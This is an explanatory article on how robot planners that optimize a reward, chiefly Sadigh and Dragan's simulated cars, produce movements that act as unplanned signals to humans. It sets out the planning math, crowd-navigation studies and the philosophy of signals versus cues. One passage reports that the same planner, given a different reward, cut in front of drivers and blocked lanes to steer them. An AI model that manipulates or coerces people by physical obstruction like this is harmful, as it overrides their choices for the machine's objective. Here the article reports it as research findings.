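# Physical actions as unplanned communication between AI agents and humans

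## Background: machines that choose their movements by optimization

A machine that moves among people can come to communicate with them through its movements without being programmed to. In the standard example, a robot car and a car with a human driver arrive at a four-way stop together, and neither has a clear claim to go first. The robot car backs up a little, and the human driver goes. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes this happening in a driving simulator, during tests of a program that plans a car's movements. The program had no rule for signaling and no representation of communication.

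The researchers had written a score that specified the outcome, and the movement came out of the calculation. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, explains that the robot car scored higher if the person went through the intersection first, and that backing up made it safer for the person to go. The movement surprised them, according to Nextgov's *These Robots Act Differently When You're Around*, and Dragan, one of the four researchers, called it "a bit counterintuitive". Quanta Magazine later described backing up as a habit that self-driving cars had developed, although these cars existed only in simulation.

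### States, actions and rewards

The program is an optimizing agent, a system that chooses actions to score highly on a numerical objective. Roboticists use the same few terms to describe such agents, whether the machine is a car, a robotic arm or a delivery robot.

The *state* is everything about the present situation that the agent takes into account. For a car, Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, lists the position, velocity and heading of each vehicle, together with the boundaries of the road and its lanes. An *action* is what the agent does at one moment, which for a car comes down to a steering angle and an acceleration. The next state depends on the present one and on what both parties do:

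$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u^R_t, u^H_t)$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u^R$ the robot's action and $u^H$ the human's. The robot cannot directly control $u^H$, but it needs some estimate of it to predict where its own action will lead.

The *reward function* assigns a number to states and actions. In driving research it is usually a weighted sum of features, which adds points for speed and subtracts them for getting close to another car or straying from the lane. The designer specifies what counts as a good result and leaves open how to reach it. This is convenient, but people are bad at listing everything they care about. Sadigh told Quanta Magazine that anyone on the street would ask an autonomous car for collision avoidance. But a car that gives collision avoidance too much weight drives slowly and brakes so much that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh has often sat in San Francisco traffic behind a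 self-driving car that had stopped for something like a drifting plastic bag. The reversing car also behaved in a way its reward function did not spell out, but with a better result.

*Planning* means comparing whole sequences of actions before taking any of them. The agent looks ahead over a fixed stretch of time, the *time horizon*, predicts the states that each candidate sequence would produce, and adds up the reward along the way:

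$$R_R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_R(x_t, u^R_t, u^H_t)$$

The agent then carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes what happened, and plans again from there. In the example, an agent that scored only the next instant would treat rolling backward mostly as lost progress. The maneuver becomes worthwhile once the horizon is long enough for the total score to include the moments when the other car moves off.

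### Planning and training

A planner does this arithmetic while the car is moving. To plan around people, it needs a *human model*, a built-in or learned prediction of what a person will do in response to the agent's actions. The 2016 car worked this way.

*Reinforcement learning* does the optimization earlier, during training. The agent repeatedly tries out behaviors, usually in simulation, and training makes those that brought more reward more likely. The result is a *policy*, a mapping from states to actions, which the agent can follow without comparing possible futures. Sadigh's work uses both methods. For an encounter between two cars, the robot plans with a model of the human driver. Routing many autonomous cars through a road network so that human drivers spread out and congestion falls is too large a problem to plan directly, so Sadigh's group trains a neural network by reinforcement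 learning instead. An MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning and control for interactions in mixed human-robot environments* (2021), also presents planning methods alongside policies learned through self-play, in which agents learn only by interacting with copies of themselves or with each other.

An unplanned signal can be harder to explain when it comes from a trained policy than from a planner. To learn why a planner made the car reverse, a researcher can inspect its human model and find the predicted reaction that made reversing worthwhile. A trained policy may contain no separate prediction of people. Its behavior reflects how its training partners reacted, and the effects of those reactions are spread across the network's weights. If those partners were other machines, the policy may not reflect human reactions at all.

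### Why treating people as obstacles leaves robots stuck

Human models of this kind came fairly late to robotics. For a long time, robots normally predicted where each person or car would go and then planned a path that avoided them. This approach treats a person as a moving obstacle whose path does not depend on what the robot does. Around 2020, Sadigh still described this as the common assumption in the autonomous driving industry.

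The Week quotes a New York Times account of a Google car that could not get through a four-way stop in a 2009 test. Its software waited for the other drivers to stop completely, but they kept inching forward to gain an advantage. *How Shall I Drive?* (2019) describes a very similar incident and attributes it to Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, so it may well be the same one. According to the paper, the software wrongly inferred that the other drivers wanted the right of way because they never stopped fully, and it held the car still indefinitely.

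Human drivers solve the problem by edging forward. *Adventures in teaching self-driving cars* (Wei, 2013) quotes a New Yorker article in which Sebastian Thrun, who led the Google project, explains what the car was missing: "The nudging is a kind of communication." By 2011, Google's engineers had programmed this in by hand, so that the car advanced a bit to show its intention if other cars did not give way in their turn. Unlike the reversing car's designers, they planned the signal.

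Researchers have measured the same failure in robots that move among pedestrians. Trautman (2013) calls it the *freezing robot problem* in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. Past a certain level of complexity, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive movements, although a workable path usually exists. This happens because a prediction about a walking person becomes less certain the further ahead it reaches, so the area where that person might be keeps growing. In a crowd, these areas merge and cover the floor.

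Trautman argues that predicting each person more accurately does not address the cause of the problem. People get through dense crowds because others make room for them, so a walker's path often does not exist until somebody steps aside. A planner that treats everyone else's movement as fixed will not find such a path, however good its forecasts of individuals are.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the argument in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, using a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A wheeled robot had to cross six meters of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, among unscripted patrons. One planner forecast each person's movement separately, including their probable destination. Another used the same kind of forecasts but added a cooperation term, which made it improbable that any two paths, including the robot's, would come too close, on the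 assumption that both parties would adjust. The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a meter of someone and neither was making progress toward avoiding a collision, at which point an operator stopped the robot. The planner without cooperation was unsafe in 63 percent of 126 runs, compared with 19 percent of 108 runs for the cooperative planner.

Another comparison bears more directly on Trautman's argument. The researchers ran a cooperative planner without the detailed forecasts of people's destinations, and it was unsafe in 28 percent of 89 runs. That was less than half the rate of the noncooperative planner that had the forecasts, so expecting people to react improved safety more than knowing where they were going. A simple reactive planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed whenever a collision threatened, never endangered anyone, but it stopped moving forward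 at crowd densities above 0.55 people per square meter.

These figures come from one room and one robot. The operator had to stay within a few meters for safety, which probably affected how the crowd behaved. Above 0.8 people per square meter, nearly shoulder to shoulder, the cooperative planners failed as well. Even so, a threefold difference over more than two hundred runs is unlikely to be due to chance.

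Trautman and colleagues remark that a stopped robot is also hard for a person to understand, because it might be off or it might be waiting. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, the extended version of the 2016 work, similarly describes cars that treat others as obstacles as physically safe but "defensive and opaque".

The survey *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026) still lists dense crowds among the open problems and calls for planners that reason better about how a robot's own actions may influence the people around it. Another approach is to avoid the crowds. People slow a robot down by triggering its avoidance maneuvers, so the planner in *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments* (Bernagozzi, Street and colleagues, 2026) predicts where people will walk and orders the robot's stops accordingly. This is sensible for a museum guide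 or a delivery robot with several places to visit, but it doesn't help a car at an intersection, which has only one place to go.

### Predicting a person who reacts

To predict a person's reactions, a planner needs a model of why people move as they do. Planners usually treat the person as an optimizing agent too, with her own reward function, $R_H$. Drivers couldn't write down their reward functions, so *inverse reinforcement learning* infers $R_H$ from recordings of human driving by searching for the feature weights under which that driving would have scored well. In a common version, a path's probability is proportional to $\exp(R_H)$, so good paths are likely but mistakes remain possible, and the algorithm chooses the weights that make the recorded paths most probable.

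The method recovers what a driver values rather than a list of her moves, so the result can apply to places that the recordings never covered. The 2016 researchers relied on this. Their algorithm had observed people on a highway, where, Nextgov reports, drivers often speed up when they have more space around them. The researchers then used the same human model to make predictions at the four-way stop. Such models can be learned from little data. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) learned the reward function from demonstrations by a single driver, among simulated cars that followed fixed routes.

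Knowing what a driver values does not yet settle what she will do, since that depends on what she expects the robot to do, which depends in turn on what the robot's planner predicts of her. Strictly this is a game with two players. Dragan gives several reasons for not solving it as one: the computation is intractable, the game has many solutions with no way to tell which of them a given person has in mind, and people do not reason like this in everyday tasks anyway. The idea of a *best response* cuts the regress short. It is the action that serves one party best, given what the other party does:

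$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H)$$

In this human model the driver takes the robot's plan as settled and makes the most of it, without trying to change it.

That last assumption is a strong one. As far as anyone can tell, it did not hold for the drivers who crept forward at the Google car, because their movements influenced the robot. The assumption also adds computing time. In the simulated driving scenarios of *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, planning around a person who responds optimally to the robot took roughly four times as long as planning around the simplest prediction, a serious problem for a car that must replan continually.

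Cruder models can still be useful if the robot keeps correcting its plan. Dragan describes an online study in which 234 people solved route-finding puzzles together with a robot avatar. The robot too generously assumed that the person shared its goal and would follow the best joint plan. Pairs finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed that plan after every target the person reached than when it kept the original plan.

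### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers also study movement as communication in a few settings besides road traffic. In a *handover*, a robot arm passes an object to a person. Dragan's group found that an arm could choose how to hold the object so that the person's most comfortable grip at that moment would also suit where the object had to go. In *shared carrying*, a person and a robot hold the same load, which transmits each one's movements to the other. On pavements and in corridors, a robot and an oncoming pedestrian may both dodge to the same side, then to the other. Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018) studied a robot that slowed and stopped to show that it would yield, while a device worn by the pedestrian conveyed the message by touch. heise online's *TUM* describes a robot from the Technical University of Munich that shifts its route slightly when a collision threatens, instead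 of halting, on the expectation that the pedestrian may shift too.

Most of the evidence nevertheless comes from driving, partly because drivers have an unusually clear need for such signals. They settle many ambiguous situations by eye contact or a wave, and a driverless car has only its movement to replace these. Driving is also easy to study. Two numbers describe a car's action, traffic rules make behavior roughly predictable, and a simulator with a wheel and pedals lets researchers record human drivers and stage near-collisions without hurting anyone. The cafeteria study, by comparison, took about three months and some 800 attempts to yield 488 usable runs. But a participant who misjudges a reversing car in a simulator loses nothing, which is a reason for caution in applying the results to real roads.

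## What makes an action a signal, a cue or mere influence

A machine can change what a person does without communicating anything to her. A delivery robot that bumps into a pedestrian moves her aside by force, whereas one that slows down in front of her may lead her to conclude that it will wait. Biologists, philosophers and roboticists have tried to distinguish such cases, but their definitions differ, so a movement can count as communication under one definition but not another.

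### Influence, cues and signals

*Influence*, the broadest notion, means changing what a person does, whether or not her beliefs change. It covers both the bump and the slowing down.

Biologists usually start from a narrower definition by John Maynard Smith and David Harper, quoted in Palazzolo's *What is Animal Communication?* (2026). An act or bodily feature is a *signal* if it alters the behavior of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receivers' response has evolved too. For example, a red deer's roar makes rivals retreat, and they have a reason to heed it because it carries information about the caller's size.

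Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, follows the language-evolution researcher Thom Scott-Phillips in distinguishing two cases where only one side has adapted to the other. If receivers evolved to respond to something that did not evolve to affect them, it is a *cue*. For example, a predator's height can warn its prey, but predators did not evolve to be tall to warn them. If a behavior evolved to affect others, but they did not evolve to respond to it, it is *coercion*, and the usual example is a push.

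Cues can turn into signals. A dog about to bite bares its teeth, and an opponent that noticed this could flee in time. Selection then acted on both animals until teeth-baring became a threat display separate from biting. Biologists call this process *ritualization*. Signals can also start from an existing reaction. In many insects, females were already drawn to large prey, and males gained matings by offering it. In *How do communication systems emerge?*, Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues describe both routes as solutions to the problem that a signal and its response are each useless without the other. Ritualization appears to be the more common route.

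In the simulations of *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, foraging agents evolved to communicate the location of food through when they returned to the nest and how long they stayed. This timing was at first a by-product of foraging. Because communication through timing built on existing behavior, it evolved faster than a signal based on amplitude, which required sender and receiver to change together. The amplitude signal never evolved when timing was available. Communication can therefore develop more readily from ordinary task movements than from a new signal.

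A post in Cognition and Culture's *'Speaking Our Minds' Book Club* argues that cues and coercion are not mirror images, contrary to what the biologists' scheme implies. Reacting to one's surroundings is useful even when no one is trying to cause the reaction, but an action meant to cause a reaction achieves nothing without a receiver able to react. People also start interpreting a robot's movements as soon as it moves, so cues exist before any optimization has exploited them.

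Cars did not evolve, so applying the biologists' definition to them requires a substitute for evolution. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Mitchell Green, whose theories Palazzolo compares, use a wider notion of design that also includes learning and deliberate invention. In Millikan's version, a thing is designed to have an effect if that effect explains why the thing exists and is reproduced. With this change, a signal is an action that occurs because of its effect on an observer, who responds because the action is informative. A cue also informs the observer, but it would have occurred even without an observer.

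The first half of this definition suggests testing a planner by removing the predicted human reaction from its human model and checking whether the agent still takes the action. The second half excludes force, because a push works however the other party interprets it, whereas communication depends at least partly on interpretation. Scott-Phillips's own definition does not mention information, an omission that Carazo and Font set out to correct in *Putting information back into biological communication*. But information alone is too weak a criterion. Palazzolo points out that a mosquito detects a mammal by its carbon dioxide, and nobody would call the mammal's breathing a message to the mosquito.

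### Grice: meaning something and being a sign of it

In 1957, the philosopher Paul Grice contrasted clouds that mean rain with three rings on a bus bell that mean the bus is full. Clouds have *natural meaning*: they mean rain only if rain follows. Andrea Scarantino's later version requires only a statistical link that changes how probable something is for the recipient. Under this version, a braking car carries information that it is about to yield, even though cars sometimes brake for other reasons.

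The bell has *non-natural meaning*, which depends on what the driver intends by ringing it. Grice required three intentions:

1. that the ringing produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief or an action;
2. that the audience recognize this intention;
3. that the audience respond at least partly because it recognizes the intention.

Most of Grice's followers have dropped the third condition, partly because people sometimes communicate by showing evidence that would be convincing anyway. Someone who holds out an arm with a rash is telling a friend about an allergic reaction, although the friend could have worked it out from the rash alone.

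The second condition sets Grice apart from the biologists. Palazzolo describes a café customer who puts an empty cup where the waiter is likely to see it. The customer wants a refill and expects the waiter to infer this, but does nothing to make the request plain. On Grice's account this is not communication. Much of what drivers do with their cars is closer to this than to an open request.

An improvised gesture can satisfy Grice's conditions the first time anyone makes it, but it doesn't meet the strict biological definition because it has no evolutionary history. The red deer's roar meets the biological definition but not Grice's conditions, unless the deer wants its rival to recognize what it is trying to do.

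### Implicit communication in robotics

The cup fits the concept of *behavioral implicit communication*, developed by the cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Luca Tummolini. As *Silent agents* (2006) defines it, an agent who wants another to understand something relies on the other watching her act. Her action is a practical one, and she needs no words or special code. *What I See is What You Say* (2004), by Tummolini, Castelfranchi and colleagues, calls this communication "parasitical" because it exploits the observer's existing ability to interpret actions.

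In *Stigmergic Cues and their Uses in Coordination*, Tummolini, Mirolli and Castelfranchi simulated the transition from observation to communication. Their agents first looked for resources individually, then began to adjust to the traces others left in the environment, and finally also acted to send messages about what kind of resources were available. A trace can look the same at the last two stages, but it becomes a message only when an agent leaves it partly for others to find. "Relying on" an observer can refer to a conscious intention or to the function a behavior has acquired, and machines can meet the definition only in the functional sense.

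Roboticists more often speak of *explicit* and *implicit* communication, but they disagree about where the boundary lies. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (Campos and Adorno, 2024) collects several definitions. Cynthia Breazeal's group, which builds social robots, distinguishes the two by intention. Explicit communication is deliberate, like pointing, while in implicit communication the information is inherent in the behavior, as with gaze. Facial expressions are hard to classify this way because people exaggerate them when they know someone is looking. Other researchers add that explicit messages must be unambiguous, and count a change of speed or direction as implicit because its interpretation depends on the context. Campos and Adorno themselves classify communication only by how much interpretation the receiver has to do.

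Implicit communication by a moving machine means conveying information through task actions such as braking or reaching, rather than through words, lights or gestures reserved for messages. Drifting toward the edge of the lane is implicit communication, whereas using a turn indicator is explicit.

Holthaus, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Communicative Robot Signals*, treat intention and clarity as separate properties. A signal may be intentional or merely a consequence of something else the robot was doing, and either kind may be explicit or implicit. In one of their examples, a mobile robot called Fetch turned in a circle to reset its navigation software, and onlookers thought it was confused or being extra careful. Holthaus and colleagues classify the rotation as a consequential, implicit signal. In their scheme, a signal need not have evolved or be intended. Every robot action that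 a person perceives gives rise to at least one signal, and even a pause can do so.

They also reject the distinction between cues and signals for robots, arguing that roboticists create a robot's appearance and behavior for communicative purposes at about the same time. Their scheme is useful to a designer who wants a list of everything people might read into a robot, but less useful for explaining why a robot moved as it did. Their argument against the distinction is also weaker when a planner or a training process chose the movement, because then no roboticist created it for any purpose.

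A still more permissive definition comes from research on groups of artificial agents. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) describes two pursuers that chase an evader and cannot send each other messages. Each pursuer gets information from the other only through the other's physical position, and Grupen calls this an implicit signal. Joachim de Greeff and Stefano Nolfi, who work on evolved robots, likewise use the term without requiring intention.

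### Three senses of "unplanned"

These definitions depend on different parties' plans, and "unplanned" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that no designer specified the signal. Google's engineers planned their car's nudging as a signal, but nobody decided that the simulated car should reverse. A designer can also specify a movement without specifying a signal. Fetch's programmers wrote the rotation, for example, but did not write it as a message.

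"Unplanned" can also mean that the agent does not represent its action as a message. A planner may predict that a driver will go if the car does one thing and wait if it does another, without having a variable for what the driver believes. Other planners estimate an observer's beliefs and score movements by how they would change those beliefs. Such a planner can produce a signal that no designer specified, even though it computes what the observer will learn from it. Conversely, the nudging was a planned signal, but the rule behind it need not include other drivers' beliefs.

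Finally, a signal can be unplanned in Grice's sense, because nobody intends the observer to recognize it as a message. The customer with the empty cup has planned what the waiter will see and conclude, but has not planned for the waiter to notice that this was a request.

In roboticists' examples, an *unplanned signal* is usually one that no designer specified and that arose from planning or training. It may still come from a program that plans every movement in detail. Whether the agent represents the signal as a message is a separate question that depends on its model of the human.

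### Four hard cases

Suppose a car brakes for a pothole and a pedestrian takes this as permission to cross. The car would have braked even on an empty street, so the braking is a cue. The pedestrian's conclusion is false but reasonable, since cars that brake near people usually do so to let them cross. If the car's planner predicts the pedestrian's reaction, it might brake ten meters earlier than the pothole requires, so as to settle who goes first. The early part of the braking would then be a signal, and the rest would still be a cue.

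A robot arm slows as one of its joints nears its limit. To a technician who knows the arm, this is a cue to the joint's position. A visitor may instead see hesitation, because people slow down when they are unsure. The visitor learned this response by watching people, so it is not adapted to joint limits. The slowing is not adapted to the visitor's response either, and the biologists' scheme has no name for cases where neither side has adapted to the other.

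A driver who edges forward at an intersection to claim a turn comes closest to meeting every definition of a signal. The driver does it to affect the other drivers, who hold back because they can see from the movement what is coming. It meets Grice's first two conditions if the driver makes the claim openly. The third is doubtful, since a car already rolling into the intersection is good evidence that it will go, whatever anyone thinks the driver intends. The same movement is merely a cue if the driver is trying to see past a parked van.

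The last case is a car that straddles two lanes so that nobody can overtake. It takes that position because of its effect on the drivers behind, who have to see it to slow down. But they would respond the same way to a concrete block of the same width, because they only need to know that the road is full. This is therefore influence by obstruction, and very close to coercion. It would become a signal if drivers started to hang back because they inferred from the car's position what it would do next.

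| Action | Biological definition, widened to learning and design | Grice's non-natural meaning | Behavioral implicit communication | Breazeal's split | Implicit signal without intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes for a pothole | Cue | No | No | Implicit | Yes |
| Robot arm slows near a joint limit | Cue, for someone who knows the arm | No | No | Implicit | Yes |
| Driver edges forward to claim a turn | Signal | Yes, if done openly | Yes | Explicit, because deliberate | Yes |
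| Car blocks two lanes | Coercion | No | No | Implicit | Yes |

The definition in the last column classifies every case the same way, so it cannot help identify which movements occur for the sake of an observer. Breazeal's split oddly classifies the edging driver's movement as explicit, although it uses no reserved gesture. Only the widened biological definition gives different names to the pothole, the claim and the blockade.

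### How people recognize a movement as a message

None of these definitions explains how an observer comes to suspect that a movement is a message. Most experiments on new communication systems avoid this problem by telling participants who the sender is or giving them a channel used only for communication. In *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009) designed the Embodied Communication Game to study the problem directly.

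Two players sat at networked computers and never met. Each controlled a stick figure in a box of four squares. The computer colored the squares at random in red, blue, green or yellow, and could repeat a color. Players could see both figures move but only their own colors. They scored a point if they ended the round on the same color, and at least one color always appeared in both boxes. A pair's result was its longest unbroken run of points, so playing fast did not help. The figures could only move between the centers of squares, which ruled out tracing letters. Players could communicate only through the same moves they used to reach a square.

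Seven of the twelve pairs managed to communicate. Their best runs ranged from 14 to 83 points, while the other five pairs never got past 7. All the players were fluent language users and had more than 40 minutes to work something out, so the five failures suggest that using movement as a message is far from obvious.

Most of the successful pairs developed their signals in the same way. They first settled on a default color, usually red, and went straight to it whenever they could. This scored better than chance but was not yet communication. After having no red square several times, one player did something odd, such as moving back and forth along one side of the box or going all the way around it. Players later explained that they had meant something like "No red!" The partner showed that they had understood by choosing a different color even though red was available. The pair then agreed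 on a second color, and through repetition the odd movement came to stand for that color. They could then easily add signals for the other two colors.

The movement stood out because the partner expected something else. In one pair, the player went up, left and down instead of straight left. Players who don't yet understand the game often wander like this, and their partners don't see a message in it. But this pair already had a default color, so the partner took the detour as a message.

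To test how much the default color mattered, the researchers changed the game so that after a pair scored on a color, at least one player would lack that color in the next round. Pairs could no longer succeed by going to the same color every time, but a complete signaling system would have worked as well as before. Only two of twelve new pairs succeeded. Across both versions, 17 pairs included a player who apparently tried to mark a movement as a signal. The partner recognized it in all six pairs that had a default color and in three of the eleven that did not.

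The numbers are small, and the measure of recognition is indirect. Scott-Phillips and colleagues counted a signal as recognized only if the pair then built a system around it, so a player who noticed the signal but could not use it counts as having missed it. Pairs that established a default may also have been better at the game overall. The comparison between the two versions avoids that problem, because the researchers changed the rules themselves, and it supports the same conclusion. In traffic, the rules and the ways people usually drive already provide expectations of this kind.

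Simulated agents do worse than people at developing communication when they have no existing cue or reaction to build on. *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication* (Blythe and Scott-Phillips, 2014) describes agents on a grid that could search for food and switch on a light, and that would have benefited from using the light to show others where food was. When the agents started out neither moving nor using their lights, communication never emerged in 500 simulations of 1,000 generations each. It could emerge if they already lit up when they found food, or if they already moved toward lights. Blythe and Scott-Phillips attribute the difference to people's ability to show that they are trying to communicate, which requires reasoning about what others intend and believe. An optimizing agent without that ability needs an existing cue or reaction. A self-driving car among human drivers has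 both, since drivers already watch other cars and respond to what they do.

### Can there be a signal without an intention?

Some philosophers would object to calling any of this machine behavior a signal, because they hold that to signal is to mean something, and a program that adds up rewards does not mean anything by the result. Grice, writing about animals, thought the intentions involved "plainly too sophisticated to be found in a language-destitute creature". The wording can also do practical harm. Holthaus and colleagues warn that robots often suggest capabilities they lack, as when a display of emotion implies that the robot can feel it. Similarly, a person who hears that a car "signaled" may believe that it noticed her and decided to be polite.

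An action's function is enough to make it a signal, even if the sender doesn't intend to communicate. Biologists have long studied signals without asking what the sender had in mind. The review *Evolutionary theory of bacterial quorum sensing* applies the distinction between signals, cues and coercion to molecules that bacteria release, and examines which of them are really signals. The answer depends on each molecule's function, not on any intention. The same question has a definite answer for a machine, because researchers can compare its actions with and without an observer.

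Millikan's and Green's theories fit some machines better than others. As Palazzolo presents them, they require something that reproduces under natural, cultural or intentional selective pressure. Reinforcement learning comes close to this, since it favors behavior for its effects. A planner that invents a maneuver once and never repeats it is a harder case. It selects the maneuver from many candidates for its predicted effect, but nothing has been reproduced. One could count this as a kind of intentional design, but that brings back the word "intentional", which the reply was supposed to avoid. It seems simpler to say that selection among candidates is enough, and to accept that this extends the theories beyond the living things they were developed for.

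The functional definition explains less about the person responding to the signal. Palazzolo notes that Millikan's and Green's accounts group signals by their effect without specifying the psychological mechanisms that produce it. A driver who waves someone through has seen her and will normally wait until she has passed. Someone who treats a car's movement as equivalent to a wave may assume that the car has detected her and will wait, but the movement can function as a signal even if neither is true.

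## How a planner arrives at a signal nobody wrote

Sadigh and colleagues built the program behind the reversing car from two nested maximizations. One predicts what the human driver will do by finding the actions that maximize her reward. The other chooses the robot's movement by maximizing the robot's reward given that prediction.

### What the modeled driver cares about

The human model begins with a list of features that might matter to a driver. The researchers add them up with weights, as the Sadigh group's poster shows:

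$$r_H(x_t, u^R_t, u^H_t) = w^\top \phi(x_t, u^R_t, u^H_t)$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of features and $w$ the list of weights. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), a companion paper on probing drivers, describes the features. Some keep steering and acceleration within bounds, and others keep the car on the road and near the center of its lane. A quadratic function of speed represents the wish to make progress. Each nearby vehicle also adds a bell-shaped penalty that is highest at the vehicle and falls with distance.

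The researchers chose the features by hand and learned the weights by inverse reinforcement learning from people driving in a simulator. The training data can also be people's preferences, according to the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020). In the companion study, the other cars in the recordings were automated and followed precomputed routes, so the weights reflect how people drive around cars that never react to them, unlike drivers at a four-way stop, who react to each other.

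With these features, a car that backs up can affect the modeled driver only through its current and future positions. None of the features describes what the driver thinks the other car is about to do or why.

### Two maximizations

The driver's best response, introduced earlier for single actions, takes the robot's whole plan as its input. With bold letters for sequences of actions over the time horizon, it is

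$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(x_0, \mathbf{u}_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x_0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H)$$

The modeled driver therefore reacts to movements that the robot has not yet made.

The robot then picks the plan that scores best once the driver has responded to it:

$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R(x_0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(x_0, \mathbf{u}_R))$$

The robot's plan $\mathbf{u}_R$ appears twice on the right-hand side. It affects the score directly, since reversing takes time and loses progress, and also through the driver's response $\mathbf{u}_H^*$, which changes with the plan. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle replaces $\mathbf{u}_H^*$ with a fixed forecast, so only the direct effect remains.

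Engineers call a system like this *underactuated*, meaning the controller cannot drive some of its parts directly. A crane operator, for example, has no motor on the swinging load and places it by moving the trolley above. Similarly, the robot car cannot control the other car's pedals, but its own movement changes how the other driver will use them.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how this leads to reversing. Suppose the human driver values waiting at 0 and going at 4 − 10/d, where d is the gap in meters between the robot car and her path. The 4 is the value of getting through the intersection, and 10/d is the discomfort of passing close to another car. The robot gains 3 if she goes and loses 1 if it backs up a meter. The gap is initially 2 meters.

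| Robot's plan | Gap | Value of going to the driver | Her best response | Robot's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 m | 4 − 5 = −1 | Wait | 0 |
| Reverse 1 m | 3 m | 4 − 3.33 = +0.67 | Go | 3 − 1 = 2 |

The robot reverses because reversing scores 2 and staying put scores 0. If the planner had a fixed forecast that the driver would wait, reversing would score −1, so the car would stay where it was. The functional definition of a signal requires this comparison, and here the car reverses only if the planner predicts that the driver will react.

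The robot in this example backs up, which looks courteous, because somebody rewarded it for getting the driver to go, as the researchers did with the real program. With a different reward, it could use the same human model to make the driver wait. If the gap were 3 meters and the robot were rewarded for going first, it could roll forward a meter, and the driver would then prefer to wait. Sadigh and colleagues' planner also cut in front of people to slow them down and blocked two lanes to push them into a third.

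This example may also explain why the car backs up only slightly. The driver becomes willing to go once the gap passes 2.5 meters. If the robot loses 1 point for each meter it reverses, its best plan is to back up just over half a meter and stop, for a total of almost 2.5 points. But this leaves the driver barely better off going than waiting. A more cautious driver, for whom going is worth only 3 minus the same fraction, would need a gap of 3.33 meters and would keep waiting.

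The robot replans after every step, so it can stop reversing if the driver sets off early. But replanning would not help with the cautious driver. At a gap of just over 2.5 meters, the human model predicts that she will go, so the robot would keep waiting for her each time it replans. To break the standoff, it would have to revise its estimate of what she wants.

### How the program finds the maneuver

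The real planner does not choose from a list of two options. Steering and acceleration can take any value within their limits, and the program improves a plan step by step, by working out which small changes would raise the score. In the companion paper, Sadigh and colleagues split the effect of a small change into the two parts described above:

$$\frac{dR_R}{d\mathbf{u}_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

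The last factor says how much the driver's best response shifts when the robot's plan shifts. The program can calculate it without trying out every response. At her best response, no small change in her driving would raise her reward, so the slope $\partial R_H/\partial \mathbf{u}_H$ is zero. It must still be zero after the robot's plan changes a little and she adjusts to it. Differentiating that condition gives

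$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\,\partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

The bracket measures how quickly the driver's reward falls if she departs from her best response. The faster it falls, the less the robot can change what she does. The other factor measures how much the robot's movement changes what suits her. If the whole expression were set to zero, the program would go back to treating the driver as an obstacle and would no longer plan maneuvers that depend on her reaction.

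This kind of search can miss good plans. In the worked example, reversing the first half meter incurs a penalty and changes nothing, so a program that looked only at small changes would never start reversing. The real human model avoids this particular problem because the modeled driver can creep forward slightly when given slightly more room. But Dragan lists poor local optima among the difficulties that grow as models of people become more complex. These are plans that no small change improves, although a very different plan would be better.

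### Inching forward to learn about a driver

A robot that doesn't know what kind of driver it faces can use its movements to find out. Dragan's account and the companion paper both describe a version of the planner for this purpose. It treats the driver's type, written $\theta$ here, as hidden, and keeps a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each type. In the experiments there were two types, attentive and distracted. After each human action the robot updates the belief by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the types that made the action likely:

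$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\, P(u_H \mid x_t, u_R, \theta)$$

The robot's reward then includes the uncertainty it removes:

$$r_R = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}, \qquad H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log b(\theta)$$

$H$ is the *entropy* of the belief, which is highest when every type is equally likely and zero when the robot is certain. $r_{\text{goal}}$ covers the ordinary task, including avoiding collisions, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to learning.

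Suppose a robot at an intersection assigns equal probability to a driver being attentive or distracted, which is one bit of entropy. If it stands still and both types of driver behave alike, it learns nothing. But suppose that when it inches forward, an attentive driver slows down 90 percent of the time and a distracted one 20 percent. If the driver slows, the probability that she is attentive rises to 82 percent, and if she does not, it falls to 11 percent. The expected entropy drops to about 0.6 bits, so the robot can expect to gain about 0.4 bits of information by inching forward.

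*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* presents both inching forward and reversing as results of the optimization. The researchers did not specify the inching, but for that car, unlike the reversing one, they added a reward for gaining information. Dragan explains that a planner able to reason fully about its own uncertainty would probe drivers whenever the knowledge justified it, but that the computation is intractable, so the group wrote the trade-off in explicitly.

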